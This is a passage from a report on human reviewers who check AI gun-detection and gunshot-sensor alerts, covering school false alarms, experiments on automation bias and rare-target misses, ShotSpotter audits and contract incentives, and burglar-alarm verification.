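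Charles County, Maryland, uses Omnilert but sends alerts only to its security team, so principals don't have to decide whether there is a gunman. The team reviews the alerts before involving the police. "Principals are not security experts," the county's safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner. In most cases, he said, he sends the principal a picture of the student, asks who it is and contacts the parents if the child was playing with a toy weapon.

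Stoddard said that his district has had no false positives, which can't be strictly true if he has had to phone parents about toys. He probably means that no alert has led to an unnecessary police response. Onijala pointed out that Baltimore County has far more students than Charles County. But Baltimore County's central staff reviewed the Kenwood alert within two minutes, so the county's size didn't stop them from doing what Stoddard's team does. Their review failed only because other people also had the alert.

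Well-documented cases in which a reviewer confirmed a real gun are harder to find. Neither ZeroEyes nor Omnilert appears to have published a full record of one, with the image, the time of each decision and what the police found. They may have good reasons, such as a criminal trial or a customer's privacy. As a result, the public has detailed accounts of review failing but only totals for its successes.

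### Where each review failed

| False alarm | Vendor's reviewer | Customer's reviewer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clute, Texas, 2023 (ZeroEyes) | presumably approved it | none known | lockdown |
| Kenwood, October 2025 (Omnilert) | approved it | canceled it within two minutes | police detained four students |
| Parkville, November 2025 (Omnilert) | presumably approved it | decision not disclosed | police searched the school |
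| Lawton Chiles, December 2025 (ZeroEyes) | approved it | none in the published procedure | lockdown and police search |
| High Tech High, publicized April 2026 (ZeroEyes) | approved it | school officials dealt with it | no police response mentioned |

In every row the vendor's reviewer approved the image, or presumably did, but none of the published accounts establishes whether the reviewer mistook the object for a gun or knowingly forwarded a doubtful picture. A vendor has an obvious reason to claim afterward that it was being cautious, and nobody outside the company can check. IntelliSee's reviewers can mark an alert as "gun" or "unclear" before they send it. If ZeroEyes had required its reviewers to do this for every alert, it could show which of the two it had meant at Lawton Chiles.

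The same mark would also help the people who receive the alert. A dispatcher who sees "unclear" can ask for a view from a second camera before telling an officer that someone has a rifle. If the vendor labels both clear and doubtful pictures "verified", the dispatcher has to treat them alike.

The main difference between Kenwood and Lawton Chiles is whether the correction reached the people acting on the alarm. At Lawton Chiles, the dispatchers who had sent the officer into the school told him directly about the band instrument, and he changed his search. At Kenwood, the cancellation went out through Omnilert, but the principal passed the alarm to the resource officer, who passed it to the precinct, so the people acting on it didn't hear that it was false. A dismissal works best when it follows the same route as the alert, which becomes harder the more people forward a picture by other means.

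Better reviewers would therefore prevent only some of these incidents. If Omnilert's reviewer had dismissed the picture of Allen, nobody at the school would have seen it. But once it had been forwarded, even a perfect second reviewer couldn't have protected him, because the district's reviewers did make the right decision.

### Why nobody can count the failures from cases

These incidents became public because armed officers came to a school or children hid in classrooms. When a vendor's reviewer wrongly approves a picture of an umbrella and a principal deletes the alert, the public doesn't hear about it. The known cases therefore overrepresent false alarms that reached the police, and probably also mistakes that happened late in the process, since errors caught early go unreported.

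Baltimore County staff received thousands of alerts in two years, and only two, at Kenwood and Parkville, appear to have become known as false alarms that brought police. If those were the only ones, police responses to false alarms were extremely rare. But the two came 18 days apart, and two incidents falling at random within two years would have about a 5% chance of being that close together. The timing may have been a coincidence. Alternatively, earlier searches may have gone unreported because reporters only began looking for them after Kenwood, or police may have become more anxious about Omnilert alerts after that incident.

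Case reports are even less useful for studying the opposite error, in which a reviewer dismisses an alert about a real gun, because if nobody fires the gun there is no incident to report.

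## Experiments on people who check machine alerts

In an experiment, researchers know which pictures show a gun, so they can count both the guns that people dismiss and the harmless objects they confirm as guns. Researchers can't count dismissed guns from a vendor's log, because a dismissed gun looks like any other dismissal there. In an experiment they can also change one condition at a time, such as how rare the guns are or whether people learn if they were right.

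*Advancements In Crowd-Monitoring System* (2023), a review of automated surveillance, reports a "notable absence" of methods for measuring how well CCTV operators and software work together. The most useful evidence therefore comes from similar tasks, such as spotting guns without software, checking face-recognition matches and searching X-rays for weapons.

### Spotting guns on CCTV

A group at Loughborough University in England studied how people spot guns on security cameras, partly to automate the job. In *CCTV as an automated sensor for firearms detection*, Darker, Gale and Blechko (2008) measured how well CCTV operators detected concealed and visible guns. They also recorded how the operators searched the picture, so that software could later copy the strategies that worked.

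In a pilot study reported in *Exploring Essential Skills of CCTV Operators*, Blechko, Darker and Gale filmed twelve men carrying either a gun or a harmless object chosen to match it, such as a two-litre bottle. Eight university staff watched 288 clips and rated whether each man had a gun. A quarter of the clips showed a man with a gun, and the gun or harmless object was hidden in half of all the clips. The viewers found more guns and raised fewer false alarms when the object was in view, but the paper gives no percentages.

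The viewers who were better at reading facial expressions were also better at spotting visible guns. Viewers most often correctly identified the men who had felt worse while carrying a gun. These results slightly support ZeroEyes' instruction to its reviewers to judge how a person is behaving. But the comparison was between two groups of four viewers, and a face may be unreadable on a distant camera. Posture can also badly mislead a reviewer, as the clarinet case shows.

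ZeroEyes recruits its reviewers from the military and the police, but experiments give only weak evidence that such experience helps. *Skills in detecting gun carrying from CCTV* (Blechko, Darker and Gale, 2008) compared eight CCTV operators, who had five years' experience on average, with eight lay people at detecting concealed guns. The difference was not statistically significant, according to *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment* (Adiarte, Carbon and colleagues, 2025). This doesn't show that the groups were equally good. The reported test statistic implies that if every operator were paired with every lay person, members of one group would do better in about three quarters of the pairs. With only 16 participants, even a gap that large could be due to chance.

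Adiarte and colleagues searched 14,812 records and found only four eligible studies of trained people spotting threats on video. In most of them, training made little difference. But the studies mostly concerned hidden objects, and gun-detection software flags only visible ones. In an experiment closer to checking gun alerts, Barton, Bogar and Kovesdi gave police officers and civilians one second to decide whether a photo showed a gun or a neutral object, and reported signs that police training helps.

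A vendor could test candidates on pictures from its own cameras instead of relying on their career history. People seem to vary in how well they do this kind of work, as the title of *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* suggests, and a test would find good reviewers who never served in the military.

### Catching mistakes that software has already made

Reviewers see only the harmless objects that the software wrongly flagged as guns. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested how well people handle this kind of software error, using faces instead of guns.

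Researchers used four commercial face-recognition programs of similar accuracy to find pairs of photos of different people that a program would mistake for the same person. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged 12 pairs chosen by one of the programs. Nine pairs were false matches and three showed the same person. The volunteers had no time limit, and the researchers didn't tell them what the program had decided.

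Face-recognition software, like gun-detection software, has an adjustable threshold. The researchers sorted the false matches by the strictest setting at which the software still accepted them. A program wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers at the loosest settings, and between one in 100,000 and one in a million at the strictest settings they tested.

| Software setting | False matches that people accepted | True matches that people accepted | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
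|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 8.5% | 67% | about 8 |
| Medium | about 10% | 67% | about 6 |
| Strictest | 21% | 67% | about 3 |

The medium acceptance rate and the likelihood ratios are calculations from the published results. The same true matches serve for all three rows.

People rejected about 80% of the software's mistakes even at the strictest setting, so their check was useful. But they accepted false matches about two and a half times as often at that setting as at the loosest one. This supports the idea that as software improves, its remaining mistakes become harder for people to catch. A gun-detection vendor that upgrades its software can't assume that its reviewers will keep catching the same share of errors.

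The stricter setting is still much better overall. It produces about a hundredth as many false matches, and although people accept a larger share of them, only about one-fortieth as many get past both checks. But the improvement comes from the software, and each human approval is weaker evidence than before. A dispatcher who learned to trust "human-verified" alerts under the old settings would now trust them too much.

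At the strictest setting, people also accepted false matches from some programs nearly twice as often as from others, although all four had similar accuracy. Gun detectors may differ in the same way. A detector that mistakes umbrellas for rifles, but in ways reviewers easily spot, could work better with human review than a slightly more accurate one whose mistakes look convincing. A school district that compares only the software's accuracy would miss this difference.

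The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as a rejection, but a gun reviewer is more likely to forward a doubtful picture. That would mean fewer misses and more false alarms.

The volunteers' ability to tell true matches from false ones, measured as d′, fell from 1.8 at the loosest setting to 1.2 at the strictest. The hypothetical gun reviewer who forwards 95% of guns and 4% of harmless objects has a d′ of about 3.4. If real gun reviewers were no better than the volunteers, forwarding 95% of the guns would mean also forwarding between 43% and 66% of the harmless objects.

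This gives a rough check on Baltimore County, where Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of flagged objects. To filter out that many, reviewers with the volunteers' d′ would have had to dismiss between about half and two thirds of the real guns. The actual share may have been lower, because gun flags may be much easier to judge than pairs of similar faces, or because the software may have done much of the filtering itself. But until somebody tests the reviewers, nobody can rule out that they dismiss a worrying share of real guns.

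Gun reviewers are trained, and training would probably have improved the volunteers' results, as Edakoth and colleagues say. But the volunteers had sharp, well-lit, front-facing photos and no deadline, while gun reviewers have poorer images and limited time. The volunteers' percentages therefore don't apply to gun review. The finding that people catch fewer of a stricter program's mistakes is more likely to apply, because it depends on the software having already removed the easy cases.

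### What the green box does to a reviewer

Edakoth and colleagues hid the software's decision because they wanted to measure people's own judgment. They warn that reviewers at work often see such information, which may make them less likely to notice the software's mistakes. This automation bias would lead gun reviewers to approve alerts for harmless objects.

They also cite earlier experiments in which reviewers made the joint result of person and software worse, either by missing the software's errors or by overruling it when it was right. Poor images made this more likely. Someone reviewing gun alerts faces a similar problem with a blurred patch from a ceiling camera, because the less the picture shows, the more the reviewer has to rely on something else.

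ZeroEyes' green box shows a reviewer where to look and that the software has classified the object as a gun. Knowing where to look helps because people can miss a gun in plain view. In *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*, only 52.6% of police trainees and officers noticed a gun on a dashboard. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), an experiment on finding armed people in images, distinguishes search errors, in which the viewer never looks at the weapon, from recognition errors, in which the viewer looks at it but misjudges it. A box should prevent nearly all search errors for the guns that the software flags, but not recognition errors.

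If only 5 flags in 10,000 show a gun, the box the software draws around an object is very weak evidence that the object is a gun. A reviewer who knew that record should give the box little weight, but a new reviewer, or one who has heard mainly about the software's successes, may trust it far too much.

A vendor could reduce that influence and keep the pointer. It could ask the reviewer to name the boxed object before deciding whether to forward the image, so that "umbrella" is as natural an answer as "gun". It could also remove any confidence score from the reviewer's screen. Reviewers would still know that the software had flagged the image, because they see only flagged images, but both changes would make their agreement less automatic.

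Omnilert lists access to video from before and after the alert among the factors that influence false positives. The extra video should also reduce automation bias, since it gives the reviewer something to judge besides the picture the software chose.

### Rare guns are easier to miss

The low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare, pushes reviewers the other way, toward dismissing real guns. In the experiment that established the effect, published by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. If gun reviewers reacted the same way, they would dismiss 30 of every 100 real guns the AI flagged instead of 7.

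Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which 40% to 60% of the images contained a target with one in which no more than 30% did. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent", by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell a target from other things didn't clearly change. They demanded more evidence before reporting a target, which reduces false alarms as well as correct detections. A review of baggage-screening research, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, describes the same pattern.

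Caruso and colleagues found no evidence that professionals were less susceptible than novices, so a military or police background is no reason to expect a reviewer to be immune. The shift also grew as targets became rarer. Most of the experiments used rates of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%. If guns appear in 0.05% of flags, the shift in a review center could be larger than in most of these experiments, but that is an extrapolation.

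The average is probably somewhat too high. Smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, which often happens when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons. Even so, the direction of the effect is well established.

It is less clear how much of this effect applies to people who don't have to search. Part of it comes from ending a search too early, as when somebody glances at a suitcase, sees nothing and moves on. A reviewer whose screen shows a box around the flagged object can't make that mistake about that object.

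An experiment by Gillies and Kosovicheva, published in 2025, comes closer to the reviewer's situation. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants first picked the item in each display that looked most like the target, then decided whether it was one. Other researchers had found that picking the closest match, without a yes-or-no decision, eliminated the low-prevalence effect. In this experiment, the effect came back when participants made the second decision. Gun-detection software does the picking and a reviewer makes the yes-or-no decision, so a box around a suspected gun probably doesn't protect reviewers from becoming too ready to say no.

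A second reviewer may not help much either. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which having two people search reduced the effect and another in which it didn't. To catch more guns with two reviewers, a vendor would have to forward an alert if either one approved it, which would also let through more false alarms.

Reviewers may also dismiss real guns because of the cry-wolf effect, in which people discount an alarm after many false ones. It differs from the low-prevalence effect because it depends on trust in the alarm, not just on how rare the danger is. The two effects are hard to separate in a review center, where guns are rare among the flags because nearly all the flags are wrong. Distrust of the software would also counteract automation bias, since a reviewer who has dismissed false flags all night is unlikely to trust the next one.

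### When rare guns make other things look like guns

People can also define a category more broadly when its members become rarer. In 2018 Levari and colleagues showed people a series of items one at a time and asked whether each belonged to a category. When members of the category became rarer, people began to include items they would previously have left out, an effect the researchers called prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer affected by it would start to accept objects that look only slightly like a gun.

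Caruso and colleagues conclude that feedback largely determines whether people become stricter or more lenient about reporting a target. If they learn after each image whether they were right, they see that the target is nearly always absent and become stricter. Without feedback, a long run of "no" answers may make them doubt their standard and relax it.

The evidence for relaxed standards is stronger for classifying single items than for searching a scene. In experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback removed most of people's bias toward strict judgments but didn't reliably make them more permissive. A gun reviewer's job resembles classification because the software has already picked out the object. Relaxed standards are therefore more plausible in a review center than in an airport, but they haven't been established in review centers.

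Review centers get feedback on only some of their decisions. If a reviewer forwards a picture of a clarinet, the school will soon say so, but the center may never find out that a reviewer dismissed a real pistol. The feedback is therefore about forwarded alerts, nearly all of which show no gun if other customers' alerts resemble Baltimore County's. A reviewer who heard about each of these false alarms would probably become stricter about what to forward, while one who heard nothing would have less reason to.

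Fear of missing a gun has the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer, even though cancers were rare. A vendor that trained its reviewers mainly on stories of missed guns might make them too ready to confirm alerts.

However, high stakes alone may not stop reviewers from missing guns. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reported that people found more of the rare targets when different targets earned unequal rewards, but that rarity had the stronger influence when the two conflicted. Fear of missing a shooter when children's lives are at risk could well matter more than points in an experiment, but it would be unwise to assume that it prevents misses.

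Experiments provide less evidence about haste. Caruso and colleagues expected short time limits to make people stricter about rare targets but found no significant difference. They point out that tasks with tight deadlines tend to have simpler displays, which could hide an effect. So the result doesn't show that someone reviewing gun alerts can safely decide in a second.

The experiments suggest that reviewers who get little feedback and are often told how harmful it would be to miss a gun will forward too many alerts about harmless objects. Omnilert's reviewers fit that description at least partly. The company wants them to forward anything that could be a firearm, and more than 99% of the alerts they forwarded to Baltimore County didn't require the police. Reviewers who hear about every false alarm and are under pressure to reduce them are more likely to dismiss real guns. A vendor that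 promises "zero false positives" puts its reviewers under that pressure.

In one shift, the same reviewer can also forward a bag of chips that looks like a pistol and dismiss a pistol that looks like a phone. A high rate of false alarms therefore doesn't mean that a review center catches nearly every gun the software flags.

### Testing reviewers while they work

Airports already test how well screeners spot weapons, which rarely appear in bags, with a method called threat image projection. The system adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. When the screener spots it, the system immediately shows that it was a test. Many countries require these tests, Becker and colleagues write, and a screener whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take more training.

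A gun-detection vendor could insert staged pictures of guns into its reviewers' queue in the same way. The system would have to block the reviewer's "dispatch" command before it reached a school or the police, and then tell the reviewer it was a test. Flags that arrived during the test would have to go to a colleague so that real alerts weren't delayed.

The vendor wouldn't need many pictures. Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 flags a month and the vendor adds 100 pictures known to show guns. If reviewers forward 95 of them, their true rate for guns is probably between 89% and 98%. If they forward only 70, it is probably between about 60% and 80%, which is a serious problem for the company. The vendor already has good evidence on harmless objects. Nearly all ordinary flags show one, so the share of ordinary flags that reviewers forward is close to their error rate on harmless objects.

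Dividing one rate by the other gives the likelihood ratio a dispatcher needs. Someone would have to look at a hundred extra pictures a month, for a few seconds each.

The test pictures would have to resemble real flags. Sharp photos of large rifles would make reviewers look more accurate than they are. Customers that hold drills could supply more realistic footage. EUSD, for example, could have supplied footage of the officers who walked past its cameras with their weapons drawn. The vendor should run the footage through its software first and use only the frames that the software flags, since only those would reach a reviewer.

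A vendor could measure automation bias with harmless test pictures. It would show some reviewers an ordinary image with a box around a phone and tell them that the software had flagged it. Others would see the same image but be told that the vendor had chosen the object at random. If the first group forwarded more of the images, the difference would show how much the software's flag influences reviewers. This would have to be a separate exercise, because reviewers at work know that the software has flagged every image they see.

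Tests might also improve the reviewers' performance. In Becker and colleagues' main experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. For 50 of the students, the researchers scattered 50 test displays, all containing a T, among the ordinary ones. The other 52 students got their 50 test displays in a single block, and half of those contained a T. Students received feedback after every test display, and both methods helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. Later experiments suggested that the tests worked mainly by making targets seem more common, though feedback increased the benefit.

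The benefit depended on how closely the test targets resembled the real ones. When the students had to look for both Ts and Os, their detection improved more for the letter that appeared more often in the tests. So a vendor that tested its reviewers only with pictures of rifles might do little to help them detect pistols.

Eye tracking suggested that the tests worked by drawing people's eyes toward objects that resembled the target. There was no sign that people became more willing to call an object a target once they had looked at it. A green box already draws the gun reviewer's eyes to the object, so inserted guns might improve reviewers' performance less than the tests improved the students', while remaining just as useful for measuring it.

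Other results are less favorable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms. The title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening. Double screening adds a second reader, so inserting test cases could still be better than adding no safeguard. A vendor that began inserting guns would need to monitor whether its reviewers started forwarding more alerts for harmless objects, such as umbrellas.

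Outsiders can't tell how well airport screeners do because, according to Becker and colleagues, the results of threat image projection are classified as sensitive security information. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a study of passenger data, also had no information on the accuracy of the people who check computer matches, so it assumed that they never fail to clear an innocent traveler.

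Airports have some reason to keep test results secret, because a published weakness might help a smuggler. A gun-detection vendor could avoid most of that risk by publishing only overall rates, without the test pictures or the results for particular cameras. A state that buys gun detection for hundreds of schools could require the vendor by contract to publish those rates, and have its own officers supply the staged footage so that the vendor couldn't choose easy pictures.

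## What human review has achieved for gunshot sensors and burglar alarms

Gun-detection vendors publish very little about how their reviewers perform, but people also check the output of two older alarm systems before police respond. ShotSpotter detects gunfire with street microphones, and auditors in several cities have compared its alerts with what officers found. Police can fine burglar alarm owners for false alarms or refuse to come until somebody confirms a break-in.

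### How ShotSpotter checks a bang

ShotSpotter's maker, now called SoundThinking, mounts microphones on utility poles and light posts. When several of them pick up the same bang, software locates the source by comparing the time and angle at which the sound reached each one. It also classifies the sound as gunfire or something else. An employee in a review center then listens to the recording, checks the waveform and how many microphones picked it up, and either alerts the police or dismisses the sound. SoundThinking aims to finish within 60 seconds of the shot. In June 2023 it averaged 43 seconds in New York City, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*.

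ShotSpotter installed its first sensors in 1996, but local police and 911 dispatchers judged the sounds until the company added its own reviewers in 2011, the Associated Press reported in January 2023. Paul Greene, an employee, said at a 2013 court hearing that reviewers dealt with false positives from a system that "doesn't have an ear to listen". The company likes to hire musicians as well as former soldiers and police officers, whom gun-detection vendors also like to hire.

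The Associated Press obtained a confidential 19-page document that gives these reviewers broad discretion. They consider whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire and whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree". If the recording is compelling enough, it may "override all other characteristics". Robert Maher, an expert on gunshot detection who read the document, warned that with an ambiguous recording "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot".

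In 2021 the company said its reviewers disagreed with the software about 10% of the time. That figure doesn't show who was right, or how often a reviewer changed "firework" to "gunshot" rather than the reverse. But it suggests that the software identifies most of the harmless sounds before review. The New York auditors write that reviewers dismiss most of the sounds the sensors detect. If both figures describe the same set of sounds, and reviewers dismiss more than half but disagree with the software on only a tenth, the software had already classed at least four fifths of the dismissed sounds as harmless.

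In one disputed case, Chicago prosecutors used ShotSpotter data to charge Michael Williams with murder. The software had classified a noise as a firecracker with 98% confidence, but a reviewer quickly relabeled it as a gunshot. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence. The dismissal doesn't show whether the software or the reviewer was right about the sound. The city had settled with Williams by March 2026.

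A ZeroEyes reviewer could not have made that change, because reviewers there see only what the software has flagged as a gun. ShotSpotter's reviewers can catch real gunfire that the software has misclassified, but they can also raise false alarms that the software would not have raised.

SoundThinking told the Associated Press that data from millions of reviewed incidents prove human review improves accuracy. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, was not convinced. He had worked on a study in which every human listener did worse than software at identifying voices, and he said SoundThinking should test whether its software does better with a reviewer than without one. In *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, Max (2023) also considers the combination of software and human review untested. Comparing alerts from before and after 2011 might help show whether review improves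 accuracy, but no such comparison appears to be public.

The company has nevertheless cited its human review when asked about possible errors in its algorithm. Its chief executive, Ralph Clark, told reporters the details were "not really relevant" because every published gunshot has had "human eyes and ears" on it, according to the Associated Press' *How AI-powered tech landed man in jail with scant evidence*. Outsiders cannot judge that answer because they don't know how often the reviewers are wrong.

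### What police found in Chicago and New York

*The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (Chicago Office of Inspector General, 2021) covers 50,176 alerts that reviewers approved and police answered between January 2020 and May 2021. The office found that police recorded a crime that probably involved a gun, such as reckless discharge or a shooting, after 4,556 of these alerts (9.1%).

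That share rises to 10.9% without the 8,346 alerts for which police recorded no outcome. The higher figure may be fairer because the office included 8,379 alerts that the dispatch system had tagged as duplicates, almost exactly the number with no outcome. If these are mostly the same alerts, police probably recorded each incident's outcome only once. By either figure, about nine in ten alerts led to no recorded gun crime.

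SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that an alert isn't false just because officers found no evidence. The gunman may have picked up the shell casings, and witnesses may have left or refused to talk. The company is right, so the Chicago figures can't give a false-alarm rate.

SoundThinking calls the alert itself digital evidence of gunfire, which assumes the point in dispute. It also argues that officers would stop relying on the alerts if they kept finding nothing. But Chicago police rules required an immediate dispatch, so officers there couldn't stop responding to alerts.

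New York's police use separate categories for alerts they couldn't confirm and alerts they judged to be wrong. The Comptroller's auditors found that police responded to 940 alerts in June 2023. Police confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), couldn't confirm 771 (82%), and judged 47 unfounded (5%), for example because the noise came from firecrackers. An alert counted as confirmed if police had physical evidence, video, a witness, a victim, an arrest or a 911 call reporting the shooting. In the eight months the auditors sampled, police confirmed 8% to 20% of each month's alerts.

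The precision of ShotSpotter's alerts that month was between 13%, if none of the unconfirmed alerts were gunfire, and 95%, if all of them were. *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them* (Tuccille, 2026) quotes a report that puts false positives above 80% in major cities. New York's rate would be that high only if nearly every unconfirmed alert were counted as a mistake, while SoundThinking would presumably count nearly all of them as gunfire.

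The company's own figures give a rough estimate of ShotSpotter's precision. In its reply to the auditors, SoundThinking (2024) cites a police report that 75% to 80% of the city's shots-fired incidents are not reported to 911. In June 2023, 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings had a matching 911 call. If those 89 were the 20% to 25% of real incidents that were reported, ShotSpotter detected 356 to 445 real incidents, and its precision was 38% to 47%.

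The estimate depends heavily on the share of gunfire that goes unreported. If that share is 88%, another commonly cited figure, the estimate rises to nearly 80%. But researchers at the Brookings Institution derived the 88% figure from ShotSpotter data, so any false alarms among the alerts would have counted as unreported gunfire. The police figure may have the same flaw.

SoundThinking attached recordings of unconfirmed alerts to its reply and said that even an untrained listener could tell they were gunshots. The recordings may well be gunshots, but the company chose them, so they show only that some unconfirmed alerts were real. New York's police department also objected to the audit because detectives may confirm a shooting after officers have left the scene, but the department doesn't track how often that happens.

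### Newer counts, and a comparison with 911 callers

The Pittsburgh City Controller's audit, *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025), compared ShotSpotter alerts with residents' 911 calls about gunfire. It found that 25% of the alerts and 24% of the calls were unfounded. Police wrote a report after 16% of the alerts and 14% of the calls. By these measures, an alert that a trained reviewer has approved is about as reliable as a resident's 911 call.

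The comparison is more favorable to ShotSpotter than it may sound, because the sensors detect shots that nobody calls about. The auditors also found that police reached the scene of possible gunfire much faster after an alert than after a call.

The auditors' headline figure is less useful. They rated 63% of ShotSpotter alerts "productive", against 61% of 911 calls, but they counted an alert as productive even when police decided that no report was needed, which is how nearly half of all alerts ended. They say they measured whether an incident had a documented result, not whether the trip was a good use of officers' time.

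Ramjee and Wong (2026) used a stricter measure in a study still under peer review, described in *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech*. Of 5,853 alerts in Detroit between February 2018 and November 2022, 798 (13.6%) led police to recover at least one gun, but only two led to an arrest. With that many guns recovered, so few arrests are hard to explain unless police very often found guns without their owners or arrest records don't link reliably to alerts. Detroit's police chief says ShotSpotter helps solve shootings.

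| Place and period | Counting rule | Share of alerts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January 2020–May 2021 | police recorded a probable gun crime | 9.1% of all, 10.9% of those with an outcome | Chicago Office of Inspector General |
| New York, June 2023 | physical evidence, video, a witness, a victim, an arrest or a 911 call | 13% confirmed | New York City Comptroller |
| New York, June 2023 | police judged the alert unfounded | 5% | New York City Comptroller |
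| Pittsburgh | police closed the alert as unfounded | 25% | City Controller |
| Detroit, February 2018–November 2022 | police recovered a gun | 13.6% | Ramjee and Wong |

### An error rate that depends on complaints

SoundThinking advertises 97% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking paid for, confirms these figures and puts false positives at 0.36% of the 270,367 alerts customers received in 2022, or about 970 false alarms nationwide.

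SoundThinking counts an alert as an error only if a customer reports it as one and the company agrees. Customers have good reason to report missed gunfire, because they may have a victim or shell casings to prove it. When officers search a street after an alert and find nothing, they usually can't show that there was no shot, so they have little to report and the alert counts as accurate.

Edgeworth tested whether measured accuracy was too high because some customers rarely report errors. It assumed that the customers who reported least often had reported errors as often as the customer at the 10th percentile, and that all the extra reports were correct. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. But a customer at the 10th percentile also reports errors less often than most, so the test can't detect a problem that affects nearly all customers, such as officers not reporting alerts they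 can't disprove.

New York's records suggest the problem is real. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% would mean about five false alarms among the city's 940 alerts in June 2023, but police judged 47 unfounded. New York may be an unusually difficult place for the sensors, or its police may not have reported those 47 alerts to the company.

### A contract that rewarded extra alerts

New York's contract set a performance target that ignored false alarms. From 2022 the company had to score at least 90% on this formula:

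performance = published alerts ÷ (published alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

If ShotSpotter fell short of the target in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, it owed the city a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. Every published alert counts in the company's favor, whether or not there was gunfire. In Manhattan in January 2022, ShotSpotter published 102 alerts, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed 2, for a score of 84%. If its reviewers had also published 100 recordings of fireworks as alerts, the score would have been 91%, enough to meet the target.

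Nothing in the audit suggests that the company padded its alerts in this way. But when a reviewer was unsure about a sound, the company could lose money only if the reviewer dismissed it instead of publishing it. In its reply, SoundThinking called the target a 90% accuracy rate, though a customer would expect false alarms to lower an accuracy rate. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* says the contract gives the company a strong incentive to over-report and sets no penalty for false positives.

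### Burglar alarms and the power to stay away

Burglar-alarm owners and companies have the opposite incentive. IPVM's *Video Alarm Verification Guide* attributes the industry's interest in video checks to rising fines for false dispatches and to police who no longer respond to unverified alarms. Both give alarm companies good reason to find out what set off a sensor, since their customers bear the consequences.

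In enhanced call verification, the monitoring center phones the owner before it calls the police. In verified response, which Salt Lake City is known for, the police come only after an eyewitness or video confirms the break-in. Both methods add information that the sensor didn't collect. A motion detector can't distinguish a burglar from a cleaner, but the owner may know that the cleaner comes on Tuesdays, and a camera can show who is in the room.

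The usual objections to verification are that it delays the police and leaves some real burglaries without a response. A drop in dispatches doesn't show whether either objection is right. Suppose, for example, that a town has 1,000 burglar alarms in a year, 20 of them caused by burglars.

| Rule | Police dispatches | Burglaries that police answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every alarm | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
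| Phone the owner first | 300 | 19 | 6% |
| Require an eyewitness or video | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The strictest rule cuts dispatches by 98%, but it also leaves 8 of the 20 burglaries without a police response, perhaps because those buildings had no camera. Dispatches are certain to fall under such a rule, since the police no longer go to unconfirmed alarms. To judge the policy, a city would also need to know how many burglaries went without a response and how long the police took to reach the confirmed ones.

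A fine raises the reviewer's threshold for calling the police, while a camera or a phone call can raise d′, the reviewer's ability to tell a real break-in from a harmless alarm. Fines help most when they lead alarm companies to install cameras rather than just dismiss more alarms.

Denver's policy for gunshot alerts is close to verified response. Police there respond to a ShotSpotter alert only if it is for three or more shots, matches a 911 call or comes from a known hotspot, according to Denver7's *Denver leaders are deciding the future of gunshot detection technology*. The 911 call is new evidence from someone other than the company. The hotspot rule accounts for how common gunfire is in the area.

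A drawback of Denver's rule is that police won't answer an alert for a single shot outside a hotspot unless someone calls 911. Between 2020 and June 2026, the system produced over 25,000 alerts and led to 655 arrests, or about one arrest for every 38 alerts. Those totals don't show whether the rule helped, because Denver7 gives no comparable figures for alerts that police ignored.

### A score for burglar alarms that doesn't fit guns

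The alarm industry has tried to replace the choice between "verified" and "unverified" with a scale. The Monitoring Association's *ANSI/TMA-AVS-01 Alarm Validation Scoring Standard* (2024) has five levels, which help police decide how urgently to respond. A person at the monitoring center assigns the level based on the alarm, video, audio and other data. Parks, in *Industry Turns to Technology*, notes that all the systems then available relied on a person to review the data.

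| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | no call to the police |
| 1 | call with little or no additional information |
| 2 | call with a confirmed or highly probable human presence, intent unknown |
| 3 | call with a confirmed threat to property |
| 4 | call with a confirmed threat to life |

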